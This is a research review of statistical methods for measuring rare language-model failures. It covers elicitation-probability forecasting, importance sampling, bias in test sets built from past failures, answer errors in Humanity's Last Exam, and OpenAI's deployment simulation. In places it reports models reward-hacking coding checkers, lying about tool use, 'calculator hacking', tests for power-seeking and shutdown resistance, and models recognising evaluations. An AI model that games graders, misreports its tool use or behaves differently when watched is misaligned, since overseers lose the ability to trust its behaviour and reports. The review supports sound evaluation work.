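The method that picked individual cases by risk found about 50% more failures than random sampling. The study classes it as unbiased, but its error was almost four times that of random sampling. The third method found the most failures, with only slightly more error than random sampling. At least on this task, it best suits a developer who wants to use the same labels to find faults and count them.

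Changing the estimator can help a little. The Hájek estimator divides the weighted number of failures by the sum of the weights instead of by the size of the pool, which adds a small bias but makes the result steadier. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests on duplicate code, it cut the error of a skewed sample from 34.9 points to 6.3, but the error with random sampling was 2.5.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) tested two versions of LURE on Gemini 2.5 Flash with labels for 1% of each benchmark. Each version beat random sampling on only three of nine benchmarks, though the averages come from just five runs. The paper's own method uses other models' past results to predict the new model's score on every question, corrects the predictions with a few new labels, and averages them without reweighting. Its main version beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. Unlike weighting, however,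 the method relies on the new model behaving like the earlier ones, and in one test a badly chosen set of earlier models increased the error by up to 100 times.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine cheap predictions with an unbiased estimate. Applied to language models, their idea would work roughly as follows. A cheap judge grades all 1,000 responses in the pool and fails 7% of them. People grade a sample of 100, and after weighting, they fail 7.5% and the judge fails 9%. The judge's figure for the sample is two points above its figure for the pool, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many bad responses. So the developer subtracts two points from the people's figure and reports 5.5%. In general,

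adjusted estimate = people's weighted rate − λ × (judge's weighted rate in the sample − judge's rate in the pool).

The term in brackets averages to zero over repeated samples, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is consistently too strict. If people and the judge tend to fail the same responses, the adjustment cancels much of the sampling error. On two image datasets where random sampling beat LURE, the adjusted method matched or beat random sampling. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues haven't tested it on language models.

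### Unbiased for the pool

Every estimate described here is unbiased only for the pool the developer sampled from. In the example, hard prompts make up 10% of the pool. If they make up only 2% of the prompts users send, the failure rate in use is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 2% ≈ 2.8%, less than half the 5.8% that a perfectly weighted sample from the pool would give. Labeling more prompts from the same pool would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

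If the developer knows what share of real traffic is hard prompts, they can weight the results for hard and other prompts by their shares of traffic. This works only if the model fails on the pool's hard prompts about as often as it fails on the hard prompts that users write, which is doubtful for a pool built from past failures. Weighting also can't correct grading errors. A judge that wrongly fails 3% of acceptable responses would add about 2.8 points to the estimated failure rate.

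## Can the worst cases in a small test predict rare failures at scale?

Weighting can't turn a sample into a failure rate if none of the graded responses fails, which often happens when failures are rare. A model may pass all 1,000 prompts in a test and still fail on some of the billion it later answers. Developers need to know what they can conclude from a test with no failures, and whether they can learn more from the prompts where the model came closest to failing.

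### What a test with no failures proves

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should change a developer's beliefs. The main example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of these prompts has only a 0.5% chance (0.99^520) of passing them all, so a clean result is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate. But a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass the whole test 95% of the time.

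| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether retraining has halved a failure rate. A test of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely to find no failures at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.03 times as likely at one in 20,000 as at one in 10,000. For the rarer fault, finding no failures is therefore almost no evidence of improvement.

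Zero failures in 520 prompts puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. This assumes the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on the same request, which a model tends to pass or fail together. If the prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, 520 of them carry about as much information as 520 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 274 independent ones.

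A skilled search for failures can provide more evidence than a large benchmark. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is acceptable rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 results without a failure to raise the odds as much that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, failing to break one multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Few developers report how often their attackers break a model known to be unsafe, and without that figure nobody can judge how much evidence a failed attack provides.

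### Elicitation probability

A pass-or-fail grade doesn't distinguish a prompt the model would get wrong once in 50 tries from one it would get wrong once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this difference with the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to a given prompt shows a given behaviour. If 1,000 people send the same message about chest pain and the model wrongly tells two of them to wait until morning, the message has an elicitation probability of about 0.002 for that fault.

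The direct way to estimate this probability is to have the model answer the same prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests and five open models trained to be safe. When the models always chose the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the models answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

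When a model answers millions of prompts, a few risky ones can account for most of the failures. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the rest each have a probability of one in ten million. In a million prompts, the 1,000 risky ones produce about ten failures, and the other 999,000 produce about 0.1.

Small probabilities can also add up. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

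chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 prompts at one in 50,000 each, this is about 86%, although no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They first convert each probability p into a score:

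ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability can't rise in a straight line for ever, because it can't exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a line by least squares:

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

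Suppose a developer tests 999 prompts. By the usual convention, the highest score represents the 1-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth highest represents the 1-in-100 prompt. If those two prompts have elicitation probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, and the eight scores between them lie on the same line, a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58.

| Prompt | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
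| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. If the line held for all prompts, the model would fail about 68 times in a million, and 25 of those failures would come from the riskiest 1,000 prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would have a 93% chance of finding no failure.

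Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, so the evidence for the method is mainly its results. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

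### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials. For each of four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method uses only the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a log-normal model, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores.

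The mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.4 for the log-normal model, or factors of about 50 and 250. The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

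These errors are less serious than their size suggests. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model but is usually tiny. If the forecast is one in a billion and the truth is one in ten million, the forecast is off by two orders of magnitude, but the error makes little practical difference. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked each answer for a key word. The mean error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts means generating a million answers.

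The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test. In the worked example, if the riskiest prompt had an elicitation probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, a line through the two measured points would predict 0.11 for the 1-in-10,000 prompt instead of 0.046. A line fitted to all ten points would change less. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability, averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random test sets cut the mean error from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude. A developer can't do this with only a few prompts, because that many test sets together use much of the larger collection. Using more prompts in a single test also helped, and for forecasts to 10,000 prompts, the mean error fell from 2.15 with 100 test prompts to 1.29 with 1,000.

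They also tested multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, with 100,000 sets of background instructions. The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the small test have pushed the probability above 50%. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal model.

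A developer can also use the forecasts to decide how to search for failures. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues compared using many prompts from a cheap model with using fewer from a better one. The forecasts correctly predicted the more productive option 63% of the time, and 79% when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time.

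None of these tests extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six.

### When the test lacks the riskiest prompts

The line can fail if the test contains no examples of the riskiest kind of prompt. Suppose one message in 10,000 describes chest pain in a mixture of Tagalog and English, and the model gives dangerous advice in response to half of these messages. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a million prompts would contain about 100. If the test misses them, its ten highest scores will all come from other kinds of prompt, and the forecast could be far too low.

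This can happen even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of users' ChatGPT conversations. The failure they measured was a response starting with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

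Those factors probably make the problem look worse than it would be in a well-designed test. Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 test prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test and were hardly extreme. The method can also forecast too high, as it did on average with 5,000 test prompts for four of five other measures, including the length and toxicity of responses. One cause is the usual convention for ranking the top scores, which tends to push forecasts up even when the tail is perfectly straight. This may partly explain why the Anthropic researchers had more overestimates than underestimates.

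If test and deployment prompts come from different distributions, the prediction's error can be arbitrarily large. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have very different extremes. For example, if a new trick for bypassing a model's safeguards appears in two of every million prompts, it barely changes the average elicitation probability, but it can raise the highest one in a million prompts from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

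Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary chatbot prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark and ordinary prompts. Finding no failures on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use unless other evidence links the two. But the gap doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike the real attacks their designers wanted to imitate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether they are.

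Drawing the test from recent conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, makes it more like ordinary use. But attackers change their prompts in response to the model. A developer can allow for some change by forecasting for more prompts than the model will answer. If prompts at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts in use should be about as risky as the riskiest of a million like those in the test. In the worked example, this raises the forecast from 0.13 to 0.26. The factor of ten is hard to justify, particularly for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

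Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on new toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 prompt sets. Earlier runs on such prompts seemed far more successful, but the researchers then found that those models no longer gave usable answers. Their replies rarely started with an offensive word because they had collapsed, many into strings of asterisks.

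### Estimating very small probabilities

Forecasting from elicitation probabilities requires measuring them, and a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers would take tens of thousands of answers to measure directly. Importance sampling needs fewer. It draws answers from a second model that gives the rare answer more often, and then weights each one to correct for this, much as a developer weights a deliberately skewed sample of prompts. With k answers,

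estimate = (1 / k) × sum of h × (probability under the tested model / probability under the second model),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the second model gives the same answer once in five. Of 500 answers from the second model, about 100 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Drawing 500 answers from the tested model instead would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer at all.

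Angell and colleagues make the second model by steering a copy of the first. They calculate the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it to the copy's activations as it writes. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may hardly ever write them. To keep the copy close to the original, the researchers can mix the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search chooses the settings.

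The estimate is unbiased if the second model has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the tested model could give. On harmful requests, and on questions meant to invite flattery or made-up facts, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary answers, so it doesn't confirm the method's estimates of much smaller probabilities.

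The method requires access to the model's weights, and it depends on an accurate judge. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate for a 1-in-10,000 fault will consist mostly of false alarms.

Even a precise estimate applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to get around any safeguards. For one hateful request, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. The team then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put versions of the same request in both groups, and the group they made predictions about was only 2.3 times as large as the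 one they used to make them.

### When importance sampling looks in the wrong place

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried importance sampling on reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The researchers wrote coding problems whose checking programs had known loopholes, and gradually trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit some of them. To detect its use of other loopholes while this was still rare, they trained a second copy to exploit those loopholes, took the opening words of its reasoning, and had the first model continue from there. They then weighted the results to correct for how unlikely the first model was to start that way on its own.

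| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early importance sampling estimates were up to 100,000 times too low. They measured the probability of a deliberate exploit, because the borrowed openings usually stated an intention to exploit the checker. But most early exploits seem to have been accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

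As with weighted test questions, an unbiased formula can still give an estimate that is too low nearly every time. This happens here because the second model hardly ever produces the most common kind of failure. The impossible estimate of 110% comes from large weights, since the formula doesn't cap the total at 100%. A developer can't tell from a low estimate alone whether failures are rare or the second model fails in a different way.

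The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Ranking the cases by their trend over the first few checkpoints put all six in which the exploit rate later passed 10% above all ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that the researchers had never trained on exploits, so separating the two groups was much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge in an ordinary training run.

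The same weakness affects searches for rare prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for inputs that made small models produce a particular token, where the probability of getting that token was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They point out that importance sampling will probably fail if the search can't find an input that triggers the behaviour, so they also tried methods that need no such input. These methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to the point where the model would produce the rare token. They beat random sampling but were less accurate than importance sampling. All the models tested had at most four layers.

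## What goes wrong when a test set is built from past failures?

Developers who want risky prompts often start with the ones that earlier models failed. OpenAI's difficult safety prompts, for example, come from real conversations in which previous models broke the rules. Such a set is easy to build and reveals many model faults worth fixing, but choosing prompts because models failed on them changes the meaning of every later score on the set.

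### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. A developer runs each prompt once and keeps the roughly 100 that fail. If the same model answers those 100 prompts again, it will fail only about 10 of them. The failure rate falls from 100% to 10%, although the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because many prompts entered the set through chance failures, most of which don't repeat.

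Real prompts differ in risk, which makes the fall smaller. A prompt with failure probability p has a chance p of entering the set and then a chance p of failing again, so

expected failure rate on the second run = (average of p²) / (average of p),

where both averages cover the whole pool. If 100 hard prompts fail 40% of the time and 900 easy ones fail 2% of the time, the first run produces about 58 failures, 18 of them on easy prompts. On the second run, about 16 of the 58 fail, or 28%. Keeping only prompts that fail twice in a row removes nearly all the easy ones, and about 39% of the rest fail a third time.

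A developer who retrained the model between the two runs could easily credit the retraining with the fall from 100% to 28%. The developer can avoid this by running the old model again alongside the new one and comparing only the fresh results. Checking whether the model's failure on a single prompt has been fixed takes more runs. If the model still fails a prompt 10% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing once, and the chance of passing every run drops below 5% only after 29 runs.

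The effect is visible in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert-level questions from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models got wrong. Of about 70,000 attempts, some 13,000 went on to human reviewers. Models still got a few questions right on the finished test, which Phan and colleagues attribute to noise in the models' answers. A score slightly above zero on a test built this way is weak evidence of progress.

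### Bias against the selecting model

A test set built from one model's failures can be unfair to that model even if every model gets a fresh run. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of ordinary prompts, always the same ones, and half of A's failures are also failures for B. On a set of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, and the scores are reversed on a set of B's failures. The ranking depends only on which model the developer used to build the set, even though the two are equally good.

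Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models and four public datasets. Two datasets asked how the meanings of two sentences were related, and two contained multiple-choice questions that required common sense. The researchers used each model in turn to filter out easy test questions:

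1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the training data, and use its internal features to represent every question.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training questions.
3. Remove the test questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round removes very few.

They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered set. Filtering with a stronger model left harder questions. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

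Nearly every model ranked several places lower on the set it was used to filter, and none ranked higher. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. Part of this is probably noise, because filtering narrowed the range of scores. With 500 questions and scores near 40%, two equally good models can easily differ by six points by chance, and on the hardest MNLI set all 18 models scored within about ten points of each other.

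Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in two rounds of one such dataset, scored well below chance on both. A model that lacked the skill would do about as well as guessing, so the lower scores suggest that the writers had selected for RoBERTa-Large's particular mistakes.

They recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging a test set's difficulty by the model that helped build it. Filtering with several different models might also reduce the bias. The models in the study had at most 1.5 billion parameters and are now very old, so the size of the effect may differ today. But the bias comes from the selection itself, which affects models of any size, so a test set built from the last model's failures will tend to make its successor look better than it is.

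Phang and colleagues found another problem, which using several models wouldn't solve. Five people had labelled each of the sentence questions, and the stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed about the questions that remained. The researchers couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for them and grading a model on how well it predicts the spread of people's answers.

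### Wrong answers in hard sets

A model can appear to fail because the recorded answer is wrong. Let e be the share of candidate questions with a wrong recorded answer, and f the model's failure rate on the sound questions. If the model never happens to give the wrong recorded answer, then

share of apparent failures caused by wrong answers = e / (e + (1 − e)f).

Suppose 2% of a dataset's recorded answers are wrong. If a model fails 10% of the correctly labeled questions, labeling errors cause about 17% of its apparent failures. If it fails only 2% of them, labeling errors cause about half. So as models improve, labeling errors make up a larger share of the failures collected from the same dataset. Berrada and colleagues saw this problem with film reviews, where most of the cases with the highest losses had wrong labels.

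Humanity's Last Exam has had this problem on a large scale. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

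Phan and colleagues later revised their paper to report that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come largely from how strictly each team defined an error.

The makers had tried to clean the test before FutureHouse checked it. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), updated that April, describes how they removed errors that the public had reported for a reward, along with questions that a web search could easily answer. The finalized test had 2,500 questions and still contained the errors that FutureHouse later found.

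Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions with experts. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives the percentage of text-only items that each of seven models answered correctly. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer changed.

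| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed, original | Changed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

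The overall gains are about a quarter of the gains on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the questions needed a correction that affected scores. The errors lowered every model's score but barely changed the overall ranking. But on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third to first.

These gains may be slightly overstated. Zhai and colleagues used models to flag suspicious questions and propose repairs, so the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions. There is now also a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* includes.

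### Humanity's First Exam

A test of easy questions can have the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected simple tasks that models sometimes fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Some questions can meet this condition by chance. If each of the five models passes a question 98% of the time, there is still a 33% chance of at least one failure in the 20 tries.

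Kelly and colleagues wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail. This gave 315 families of five prompts. Four people then answered each original question, and the researchers kept the 251 families for which at least three people answered correctly.

An audit then removed 115 of those 251 families (46%) because of ambiguous wording, inaccurate recorded answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. It removed them even though most of the people had given the recorded answer to every original question, so their agreement was not enough to show that a whole family was sound. The audit seems to have worked, since Claude Fable 5.2 checked the answers marked wrong on the finished test and flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

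The researchers also reduced the bias against the models used to select questions. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 were released after they finished collecting questions. Each model answered every prompt six times, so one unlucky answer counted for less. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. Its chance of getting all 16 answers right, with four tries at each of the four remaining prompts in a family, was 92.4%.

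Some selection bias remains, because the tested models' answers helped guide the audit. When no variant had a fault, the researchers also dropped one that models passed often, which made the test harder. Kelly and colleagues say that the questions are not a uniform sample of everyday requests. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% failure rate on this test therefore does not estimate how often it fails simple requests from users.

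Failures that many models share also need rechecking. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures. The family had passed the audit, so the models may share a real weakness, but a subtle fault in the picture or the recorded answer would produce the same pattern.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) chose its 2,876 questions about images without requiring that any model fail them. Each question had to be clear, have only one right answer, be easy for people, and be impossible to answer from the text alone. A developer will probably find fewer failures per question this way, but the score isn't biased against any particular model.

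### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most direct test of whether past failures predict what a new model will do in use. Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a uniform sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. It cuts each conversation off after the sampled message and has the unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders count 20 kinds of fault in these responses, then count the same faults in real conversations after the model is released. The study covers four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

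Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with forecasts based on OpenAI's hard prompts. Both methods covered 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 92% of them, and the hard prompts predicted 54%.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of the hard prompts on this topic, so the hard prompts predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7, a difference that could easily be chance. But leaving extremism out favors the hard prompts, because a test that never finds a failure can't show whether failures are becoming more common. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

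The hard prompts' errors may have arisen because the prompts mostly measured how strict each model was in general on borderline requests, which is a poor guide to how often any one fault occurs in ordinary conversations. On the hard prompts, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in all eight of the other categories, and GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5.1 in all eight. In real use, each release made some of these faults more common and others less common.

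The researchers also compared forecasts of the rates themselves for GPT-5.4. They converted the hard-prompt results into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. The table shows some of the forecasts, in faults per 100,000 responses.

| Fault | Real rate | Assuming no change | Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
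| Harassment | 63.4 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 65.0 | 198.2 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 11.0 | 1.7 | – |

The simulation's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the hard prompts' forecasts in six of nine categories, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The hard-prompt forecasts also relied on a line fitted to only three models, so some of their errors may come from the fit.

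### Where the simulation failed

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same fault rates as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This limits its use for estimating rates, because a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change.

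The largest error was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations it had already had with users. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real fault rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real product. Starting from an older model's conversations mattered less, and on its own would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed.

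Tool use will be harder to simulate accurately. A response may depend on a web page or file that has changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model that acts on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding work, a language model imitated the tools' replies. A second model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but a realistic continuation doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the fault rate.

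Because outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, which is more than chance but far from reliable.

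### What failure-based sets are for

Defenders of failure-based sets can reply that these are stress tests, built to show how a model behaves in rare or dangerous situations, not to estimate rates. Williams and colleagues agree and call such tests "crucial" for stress-testing and rare risks.

This is a good defence of building the sets, but it doesn't justify every use of them. If two models each answer the same hard prompts several times, and neither was used to select the prompts, the results fairly show which model handles those prompts better. This doesn't mean that model will cause fewer failures among users.

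A stress test also becomes less useful over time. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 failed none. In real use, the failure rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses. The old prompts no longer revealed a fault that was still almost as common as before, so OpenAI would need new ones to keep testing for it.

### Reusing the same set

Scores can also improve because a developer keeps choosing whatever does best on the same test. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a model on 200 prompts, and every version has a 30% chance of failing each prompt. On average, the best version will fail only about 24% of them, by luck. It will still fail about 30% of new prompts. Training on the test prompts, or on close copies of them, can produce a much larger gap between the two failure rates.

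The usual precaution is to keep some questions secret. Phan and colleagues held back a private set to check for overfitting, and Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 prompts. The published prompts rank models almost exactly as the full set does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If a later model does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, overfitting is a likely explanation. Neither group measured how much reuse has inflated scores.

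### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own past work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

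Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. In tests for scheming or cheating, explicit mentions of being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. In the simulated conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real conversations.

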